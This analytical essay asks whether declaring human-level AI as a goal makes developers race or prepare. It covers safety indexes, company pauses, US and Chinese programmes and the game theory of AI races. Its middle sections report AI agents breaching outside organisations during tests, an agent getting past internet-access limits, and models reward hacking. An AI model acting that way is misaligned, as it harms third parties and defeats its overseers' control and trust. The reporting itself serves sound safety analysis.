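For most other products, demand seems enough to explain the move towards agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that people who ask for directions want to reach their destination and would happily skip the driving. A business that pays for advice on unpaid invoices would rather pay for a system that collects the money. It will also pay more for a system that can finish a long job, because that saves more wages.

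Customers have less reason to ask for breadth. A company that uses AI to collect invoices does not need a model that understands virology, but it gets one because developers find it cheaper to train one general model and sell it to everyone. Commercial incentives can therefore lead developers to build broad, autonomous systems that work on long tasks, even if nobody involved wants human-level AI.

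Ordinary buyers want an agent to stay within their budget and leave their other files alone, and they might accept an approval step before large payments. A laboratory trying to match human abilities has more reason to see every approval step as a sign that its work is unfinished. This difference is modest, and it will shrink if agents become reliable enough that customers stop asking for approvals.

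Giving up generality would not remove every danger. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon with a model powerful only in biology. A model could also enable large cyber attacks without being good at anything else. Some organisations are already building specialised biological models, so a company that abandoned AGI to work on drug discovery might reduce one risk while adding to another.

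Most of these are cases of misuse, in which the system does what its user wants. Transformer accepts that loss of control depends on AGI, though this may slightly understate the risk from narrow systems. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out what was wrong. They were eventually able to stop it because the software couldn't understand or resist what they were doing. The narrow systems weaken the case for treating AGI as the only serious danger, but they don't show that a general agent would be as easy to stop.

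The fourth premise holds for some versions of the goal, particularly the automated AI researcher and any specification based on replacing a whole employee. It is a much weaker explanation of why companies sell agents.

### Chasing something out of reach

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the pursuit of superintelligence will fail but is still harmful. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) responds to Anthropic employees who had said that the AI they were building might kill billions of people. He writes that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI, that nobody knows how to, and that it would take many key innovations beyond larger language models. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s to avoid technical details.

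The results of 2026 make some of Newport's argument hard to maintain. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published measurements of AI doing AI research before he wrote, OpenAI only four days earlier. The companies made those measurements themselves, and the results are clearer evidence that AI can be a fast assistant than that it can be an independent researcher, but they are technical details. The year's gains in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 also count against his certainty, although they did not come from larger language models alone.

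None of this amounts to superintelligence, so Newport could still be right that it is out of reach. But he is too confident, given that he doesn't name the missing innovations and no one can check how many remain. Fixing Claude's weakness at choosing research problems may require one of them, or more training may be enough. Anthropic says it is unclear which.

Newport argues that the goal can cause harm, and his example is OpenAI's hacking experiment in July, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He says that millions of programmers use similar agents with few problems, but that OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran large numbers of them behind poor barriers. In his view, it did so because it wanted a good result on a test that it saw as a step towards superintelligence. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto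 a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest.

Newport concedes that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may also have encouraged it to pursue the result. He thinks futurist beliefs mattered more, based on conversations with people connected to the companies, which outsiders can't check. If he is right, the experiment is better evidence for the third premise, that the goal lowers caution, than for the fourth. His comparison with the programmers' agents suggests that OpenAI could have used much the same technology without the attack.

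## Whether the goal brings more preparation for danger

A company that expects to build a human-level machine has much more reason than one that expects to build a better search engine to study how such a machine could go wrong. People who accept the first four premises can still defend the goal, because the developers who expect a dangerous machine may be the only ones who prepare for it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes this case for his own company, Anthropic. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also expects Anthropic's race to the top to reduce the risk from its rivals' models.

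### Expecting the machine and wanting it

This argument depends on expecting a dangerous machine, and people can expect one without wanting to build it. The city in Everitt and colleagues' comparison puts up earthquake-safe buildings but doesn't cause earthquakes. A company that adopts the goal may make a dangerous machine more likely, so its preparation has to offset that added danger before it does any good.

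Let a be the chance that such a machine arrives within some period, and d the chance that it then causes a disaster. The overall chance of disaster is

a × d

If the goal raised a from 40% to 60%, to use illustrative figures, preparation would have to cut d by a third to keep the risk from rising. In Gan's model, a fivefold increase in safety research cut the chance of catastrophe by about 28%, which would fall slightly short. If human-level AI will be built regardless of anyone's goals, a stays the same and any useful preparation lowers the risk. So people who doubt the second premise should find this defence of the goal more persuasive than people who accept that premise.

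Some people have also prepared for danger while working for organisations that had not declared human-level AI as their goal. Amodei dates his work on the risks of AI to 2016, five years before Anthropic, and refers to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Three of its six authors, including Amodei, worked at Google Brain. The paper discusses problems such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to, or covers up a mess instead of removing it. Google Brain, a laboratory with practical aims, was evidently willing to pay for such research, but Amodei left for OpenAI the same year.

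### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a detailed attempt to compare how well AI companies have prepared for danger. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts graded it.

The domain closest to the argument is existential safety, which concerns extreme risks from AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The four indicators in this domain are a company's strategy for those risks, its monitoring of models used internally, its own safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

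| Company | Overall score (grade) | Existential safety | Has published its own safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | D | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | F | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | F | No | No |
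| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | No | No |

Small differences between grades mean little here. Elsewhere in the same report, the Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C+ and implies that the top grade for existential safety was C−.

The three leading AI companies have all done research on AI systems that do not exist yet. In April 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team published a long technical plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, which it defined as AI that roughly matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults. In 2023, Anthropic described how its work would change depending on whether alignment turned out to be easy, difficult or close to impossible. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research in February 2026.

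The goal of human-level AI should make the most difference to research on controlling machines cleverer than their supervisors, because no customer pays for such research. The three companies with the best research records have all put human-level AI, or something very like it, at the centre of their plans, which gives some support to the argument that the goal brings more preparation for danger.

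The reviewers' ranking is limited support for the idea that the goal brings more preparation for danger, because they put these three companies ahead of the rest mainly for their research and their help to outsiders. They found no explicit strategy for keeping AGI under control at any of the three, and no public plan that quantifies the risk of failure. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

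Counts of safety papers also do little to show whether the goal brings more preparation. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024, but it covered only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Any such count also depends on what people call safety research. A paper on making a translation system more reliable might not qualify, even if the same method would help control a more general system.

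### No real comparison group

The index cannot show whether companies with the goal score higher than companies without it. This is because, according to the Future of Life Institute, the companies it assessed aim to develop AGI or superintelligence, and many expect to succeed within two to five years. They include Alibaba, where the 2020 survey of AGI projects found no such project.

The index does show that having the goal is not enough to make a developer prepare for danger. DeepSeek scored 0.47 and Anthropic 2.66. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index partly because it continued to invest in research towards superintelligence, but the reviewers found little sign that it had engaged with existential risks at all. xAI did not do much better. Most projects in the 2020 survey also had no visible work dedicated to safety.

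Mistral, a French company, may be an exception to the institute's description. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI, and the Future of Life Institute reports that its leaders play down risks from frontier models and sometimes dismiss them. Mistral came last, which fits the argument from preparation, but any given company would have a one-in-nine chance of coming last even if the goal made no difference.

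Mistral, which releases open models that anyone can download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The complaint has some merit. One indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks from AI, and another is whether companies developing AGI have published strategies for dealing with those risks. A company that does not believe in AGI will do badly on both, however safe its models are. But a company that wants to build superintelligence is unlikely to do well on an indicator that rewards support for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

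Several other differences between the companies could explain the ranking:

- The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Their average score was 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the other four. Answering gave the reviewers more to credit, and whether a company answered is itself one of the indicators.
- The three companies with failing grades all started in 2023. Anthropic is only two years older, so age cannot be the whole explanation, but a young company has had less time to write policies and publish research.
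- A large company can employ people whose whole job is to write whistleblowing rules or arrange outside tests. A small one may have the same intentions and no one to carry them out.
- The leaders have more dangerous models to prepare for. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, which would be a good reason for caution at a company with any mission.

It is harder to separate the effect of the goal from the effect of who joins the company. People who expect AGI and worry about it often look for work at companies that are trying to build it, and some have founded such companies. Their worry could explain both the goal and the safety research. In that case, adopting the goal would not by itself lead Mistral to do safety research like Anthropic's, and Anthropic's researchers would still worry if their company dropped the goal.

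### Preparation as the machine gets closer

Comparing each company with its own past avoids some of these problems. If expecting AGI makes companies prepare, their preparation should improve as they come to think it is close.

The Future of Life Institute had also graded eight of the companies in winter 2025. Since then, Meta's grade had risen, three companies' grades had stayed the same, and those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen, although OpenAI's fall may only reflect the confusion over its grade. The institute had added indicators on major incidents and military use since winter, and one new reviewer had joined. Those changes could have lowered some grades even if no company had become less careful.

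The companies' own documents are clearer evidence. In the first version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" further development or deployment if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. In the second version, it wrote that its response "may involve" such a pause, and the third version contained no such commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its highest danger level with an instruction to develop with mitigations. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards, and Anthropic's promise to pause now depends on how far ahead it is.

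All four companies now describe the dangers they look for in more detail. Google DeepMind added manipulation and misalignment to its framework, and Meta added loss of control. The expectation of powerful AI seems to make companies study the danger, but it has not made them more willing to promise that they will stop. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, complained that companies used to promise safety measures appropriate to a system's abilities and now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

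### How the models behave

These grades measure how companies govern themselves and what they disclose. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use. A company could write excellent policies and still release a model that cheats.

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker in December 2026 that tests behaviour directly. One of its measures is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

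OpenAI and Anthropic also led the index, so their policies and their models' behaviour agree here. Google DeepMind has had the goal longest and came third in the index, yet one of its models cheated in well over half of the scenarios. That was a Flash model, from the smaller, cheaper part of Google's range, and Google's newest large model might do better.

Google did much better against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in something a model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Ordinary commercial interest could explain the strong defence, since a business will not let an agent read its email if any stranger can give the agent orders.

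Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, but its result is weak evidence that companies with ordinary commercial aims prepare less, because Nemotron is an open model and open models generally did worse than closed ones. Open models from Z.ai, which the institute describes as aiming at AGI or beyond, were also among the worst on reward hacking. Nvidia also worked with Gray Swan on 12 new safety benchmarks, which others can now use.

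### The incidents of 2026

During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside systems without permission. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not catch the attack in time to stop it. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in tests going back to April.

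These companies had published safety frameworks and employed safety researchers, yet their preparation had gaps. In some cases the preparation also created the opportunity for the accident. Companies test whether their models can hack because they expect the models to become dangerous, and the breaches happened during such tests. A company that never tested for hacking ability would not have had the same accident, but it might have sold the model to the public without finding out what it could do, as developers have done with other unforeseen abilities.

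All four companies pursue very general AI, so the incidents cannot show what developers without that goal would have done. They also cannot show which company is most careless, because a company that runs more tests or reports more of its failures will appear to have more incidents.

### Stopping after an accident, and before one

The same companies also held back more in 2026 than in earlier years. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got past limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet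 curbs*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* states that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI's pauses came after things had gone wrong. Any company whose product had attacked another business would have strong reasons to stop and investigate, so the pauses are weak evidence about the effect of the goal. The decision on GPT-6.1 is more like preparation, because OpenAI ran a test and acted on a bad result before the public had the model. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, since customers would not have wanted an agent that exceeds its instructions.

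The restraint was also brief. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, less than two months after the reports about GPT-6.1, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*. That may have been enough time to fix the problem. The new model's low rate of reward hacking is consistent with a fix, although reward hacking is a different fault from exceeding an authorised limit.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if he wasn't satisfied in January.

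Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that alongside the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens. It also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all". Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

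Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help make later models more capable. A company would be unlikely to adopt this rule unless it expected something like AGI, because a company that saw its model only as a writing assistant would have no reason to worry about what the model might do to its successor. The rule is therefore among the better examples of caution that comes from the goal, but it also guards against a danger that Anthropic creates by using its models to build better ones. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 days or more.

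### Is six weeks a long time?

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. It would halve the lead of a company that was three months ahead. But it would lengthen the dangerous period by only about 8% for Gan's racing laboratories, which get through that period in 18 months.

Sympathetic readers say that Anthropic gave up more than time. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley wrote that moving researchers away from capability work was a sacrifice too. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission.

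The harshest reading comes from *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, which argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, nobody outside will see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and the company itself decides what counts as that work and what counts as capability research.

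Tech Trenches also objects to the timing. Anthropic went public on 19 November, 11 days before the announcement, and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the news, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already listed the delay as a business risk in an October filing for investors. The author takes this as a sign that the company really did delay something, since false statements to investors can bring legal trouble.

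If the October filing describes the same delay, it weakens the suspicion that Anthropic invented the pause to impress the public after its listing. Anthropic could still have had commercial reasons to pause. A company that sells mainly to businesses may earn more in the long run by looking trustworthy, and a stolen model would be a commercial disaster as well as a danger.

Zvi Mowshowitz is less suspicious of Anthropic's motives and more worried about its plan. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but sees no argument that good execution and moderate caution will be enough for a superintelligence. He has also found the risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google valuable, because they often reveal things embarrassing or alarming for the companies. These reports are a product of preparation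 that outsiders can use, but he fears that a company could easily write one that met the requirements and revealed little.

His criticism is the most damaging to the argument from preparation. Anthropic could be entirely sincere, and its delay could do harm, yet its preparation could still fall far short of what a superintelligent machine would require. In *AI #197*, Zvi adds that the companies lack a good plan even for a superintelligence that does what its developers want, because people would be under strong pressure to hand control to it.

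### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would compare companies that have declared the goal with companies that have not, all with equally capable models and similar budgets. Very few companies would qualify for the second group, because a developer that can afford a frontier model has usually adopted the goal by the time it builds one. If three of nine companies lacked the goal and took the last three places for safety, this would happen by chance only 1 time in 84, which would be much more persuasive than Mistral's result alone. But the companies would also have to be similar in age, staff and openness.

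A company that changed its position on the goal could provide better evidence. Meta declared the goal in January 2024, but the Future of Life Institute didn't publish its first index until that November, so there are no grades from before the declaration to compare with Meta's later ones. Researchers could still look at how many people Meta employed on safety before and after the declaration, and whether that number grew faster than its AI staff as a whole. They would also need to account for the new laws and more capable models of the same period.

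Outside inspectors would have to collect the evidence in the same way at every company. For accidents, they could count unauthorised actions per thousand hours of testing, so a company would not look worse because it tested more. For pauses, they would need to see the original schedule before anyone changed it. They would also need to judge whether the safety work had succeeded, since a company can move 100 people to alignment without making a model safer.

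The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the auditors ask the same questions and publish the answers, outsiders could have much less to infer from policies and essays. But a rule for frontier developers will mostly produce information about companies that already have the goal. To learn what the goal adds, auditors would also have to visit companies that train large general models for ordinary business reasons, and ask what they would do if one of those models turned out far more capable than intended.

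## Government programmes with human-level AI as their aim

Most organisations that have declared human-level AI as their goal are companies. A state that adopted the goal could spend more than any of them, keep its work secret by law, and treat a rival's success as a threat to its survival. No higher authority could stop it from skipping precautions. If the goal makes companies race and take less care, it could have a much worse effect on states, so it matters which governments have declared it.

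### What governments have declared

A government can pay to build human-level AI, promote the use of existing AI, or oversee the companies that develop AI. Only the first kind of programme has human-level AI as its aim, though politicians tend to call all three a race.

| Document or body | Date | Main aim | Build, use or oversee |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | November 2024 | "Racing to and acquiring" AGI | Build, but only a proposal |
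| America's AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Global dominance in AI | Mostly use, and help for industry |
| Genesis Mission, United States | November 2025 | Faster scientific research | Build and use AI for science |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Controls and audits at AI companies | Oversee |
| New Generation AI Development Plan, China | July 2017 | World leadership in AI by 2030 | Build and use many kinds of AI |
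| "AI+", China | August 2025 | AI throughout the economy and public services | Use |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Since 2020 | General AI | Build |

The commission, which advises Congress, made the plainest American statement of the goal when it put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI first among its 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, it defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every kind of thinking and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task."

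Congress does not appear to have funded the programme. The defence authorisation act for 2026 instead required the Pentagon to form a committee to study where advanced AI, including AGI, was heading and how the department should adopt and govern it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who had defended the proposal to reporters, later became an under secretary of state and was in the American delegation to a summit in India in February 2026. But the official message there was to promote AI adoption and American AI exports and to reject global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

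The declared aim of the Genesis Mission is to speed up science, though President Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project when he launched it by executive order. Under the order, the Department of Energy connects its supercomputers and scientific data, trains models on the data, and uses AI agents to test hypotheses and automate parts of research. A system that could do nearly all research would be close to AGI, so the mission might produce general ability as a by-product.

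US government statements about AI became harder to interpret on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. A spam filter can therefore count as Super Intelligence. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress could write into law.

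In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America ahead in the field. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It coordinates policy, and its creation did not commit the government to building superintelligence.

The Accord doesn't do that either. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also makes each company "responsible for developing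 its own technology", so the government has left development to the companies.

China's national documents also set no date for human-level AI. The 2017 plan called for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. It supported research on brain-inspired computing, among many other subjects. The AI+ policy's numerical targets are for use, with AI devices and agents meant to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

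The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is named for its goal. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, left the University of California, Los Angeles, to start it with state support. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated child that it compared to a three- or four-year-old. Zhu doubts that large language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and wants machines that learn many tasks from little data. In 2023 he proposed that China give AGI the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites. BIGAI is a state-backed attempt to build AGI, though it is much smaller than the national effort Zhu asked for.

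Earlier governments had come closer to a public programme for thinking machines, Japan with its Fifth Generation project and the United States with Strategic Computing. Officials in neither country thought a rival's lead might be fatal.

### Whether China is racing for AGI

American supporters of a national programme usually justify it by pointing to China. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke, disputes this. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that its top leaders have not made AGI a national target. They found no sign of a large state investment like the Manhattan Project, and say the government mainly wants to use AI to move the economy away from low-cost exports.

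In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the city of Beijing published measures to promote it the following month. The phrase can mean artificial general intelligence, but Chinese officials also use it for general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. Always translating it as "AGI" may therefore overstate the officials' ambitions.

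For *China's Cognitive AI Research*, CSET had specialists assess Chinese scientific papers and concluded that China's public claim to be working towards AGI was genuine. CSET's researchers also note that some of this work uses brain-inspired methods or robots, so counting only large language models would miss it. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate aim.

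Both accounts could be correct, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mostly describe what the national leadership has prioritised, while CSET examined what scientists are doing. People in a country can try to build AGI without their government racing another country to build it. The American government, for example, had no AGI programme when OpenAI wrote its charter.

China's open models are a further reason to doubt that its leaders think they are in such a race. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of powerful models for anyone to download. A government that expected these models to lead quickly to military supremacy would have good reason to stop their release. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that neither China nor the United States has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that the US government has allowed Nvidia to ship H200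 chips to China under certain conditions.

China's reasons for holding back are harder to know. Its leaders may not want AGI, may doubt that it can be built, or may lack the chips for an all-out attempt. If chips are the reason, Chinese policy could change as soon as the supply improves. A secret programme is also possible, though one as large as those of the leading American companies would be difficult to hide.

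Ó hÉigeartaigh has gone further elsewhere, calling the story of a race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies repeating the story in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The article draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it does not independently support his view. But the companies have an obvious interest in the story, since they have used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue for more power stations and fewer regulations.

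Talk of a race affects how officials weigh safety. Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance's worry that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI if their country paused. It also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who wrote about military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz cited the race as a reason not to burden AI developers with regulation.

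Fear of a rival's AI, including ordinary military systems, was enough to lead these officials to that conclusion, with or without a government AGI programme. So for states, the third premise seems partly right. Believing that another country wants AGI can make officials less careful, but that belief can spread even if neither government has declared the goal.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government's reasons for starting an AI race are also reasons to avoid one. They write about superintelligence because it offers the clearest case for racing.

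The case for racing depends on two assumptions. The first is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. That state would have to overcome even an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the gain in ability would have to be too fast for rivals to keep up or intervene. The second assumption is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. A government that did not know what superintelligence could do would have no reason to race for it.

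Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and follow them to three dangers.

- **War.** If superintelligence would leave China defenceless, a rational Chinese government might attack American data centres before the project was finished. It might use hackers or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. If it could steal the research instead, it would have less need to attack, but then the United States would lose its lead.
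- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat the world's armies would be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it. Very fast progress would leave them little time to develop better controls, and a race would tempt them to spend less on the work.
- **Concentrated power.** Whoever commanded the system at home would have the same advantage over fellow citizens that the state had over foreigners. A president, general or company director could use it to seize power, so a project to defend democracy might end it.

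A state could avoid the first danger if its rival did not understand superintelligence, could not detect the project, or expected to win anyway. Katzke and Futerman reject all three as a basis for policy. A rival that did not understand superintelligence would not be racing, so the state would not need to race either. A project of this size would be hard to hide. A rival that expected to win would have to be very close, which would leave no spare time for safety.

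The argument is good against people who hold both assumptions, but it has little force against anyone else. If AI improves gradually and spreads through many economies, the first state to reach a given level may gain no decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a state might gain more from using AGI widely than from developing it first. The argument is therefore much weaker against a government that wants human-level AI for its hospitals and factories than against one racing to superintelligence for military supremacy.

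### The reply that a rival may get there first

One objection to restraint is that if one country holds back, it will let the other win. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this objection holds. In their example, the United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China develops superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned with its own survival would choose the 10% risk and go ahead.

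The answer changes if the project could also start a war. With an independent 15% chance of a ruinous war, another illustrative figure, the total risk of going ahead would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%. Holding back would then be slightly safer, even though China might not do the same.

Katzke and Futerman go on to compare two kinds of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if the other will, and races only if it expects the other to race. They give illustrative values of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table gives the 2 to the state that held back, but their definition of a trust dilemma requires it the other way round.)

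These numbers can show how much trust a state would need. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back, and let w be the value of racing alone. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth wp + (1 − p). So holding back is at least as good when

p ≥ 1/(11 − w)

If racing alone is worth 2 (w = 2), the state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival won't race. If racing alone were worth 9, it would need to be 50% confident. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

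The disagreement is therefore mostly about w. Someone who expects the winner to control its machine and rule benevolently will give w a high value. Katzke and Futerman give w a low value because they expect war, loss of control or tyranny. Their table makes this view precise but isn't evidence for it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead. He argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on alignment, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that China might attack before the United States had won, that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home, and that the plan depends on a government that cares about alignment. Hegseth's remarks are not encouraging on that last point.

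Katzke and Futerman think states could build enough trust by monitoring each other. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and to look different from civilian AI work. The second expectation now looks weak, because companies train their most general models in enormous data centres for ordinary customers, and satellite images cannot show whether the computers inside are being used to serve those customers or to design a successor model. The essays in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) are more pessimistic, arguing collectively that traditional arms control does not suit AGI.

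### The Manhattan Project and the German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which many advocates take as their model, also began with fear of a rival. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists and controlled Czech uranium mines. By 1945 the project had cost about $2 billion, and at its peak it employed roughly 130,000 people.

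Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. In 1942 its officials concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they left the physicists with a fairly small reactor project. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the Germans had made. The last German reactor experiment, in early 1945, failed to produce a self-sustaining chain reaction.

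The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, at the end of 1944 because the threat of a German bomb had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July and bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

The project had acquired other purposes by then. The war with Japan continued, and as early as 1943 the officials in charge had discussed using the first bomb against the Japanese fleet. Some were also thinking about the Soviet Union. These purposes gave the project reasons to continue, but the reason many scientists had joined no longer applied. A programme with thousands of staff and a nearly finished machine is hard to stop, even when its original justification turns out to be mistaken.

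A government racing China to AGI could make a similar mistake about its rival. But one false alarm doesn't show that the next alarm will be false, and nobody in 1939 could have known how the German work would turn out. The United States also had no safe way to ask Germany about it, whereas today's governments can talk to each other, read each other's research and test each other's published models.

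The comparison fails in two more important ways. Physicists at Los Alamos could tell whether they had succeeded by whether the bomb exploded, but nobody has an equally clear test for human-level intelligence. Atomic bombs also had no commercial market, so without the state there would have been no bomb in 1945. AI companies already spend enormous sums on general models, and they would carry on if a government cancelled its own programme.

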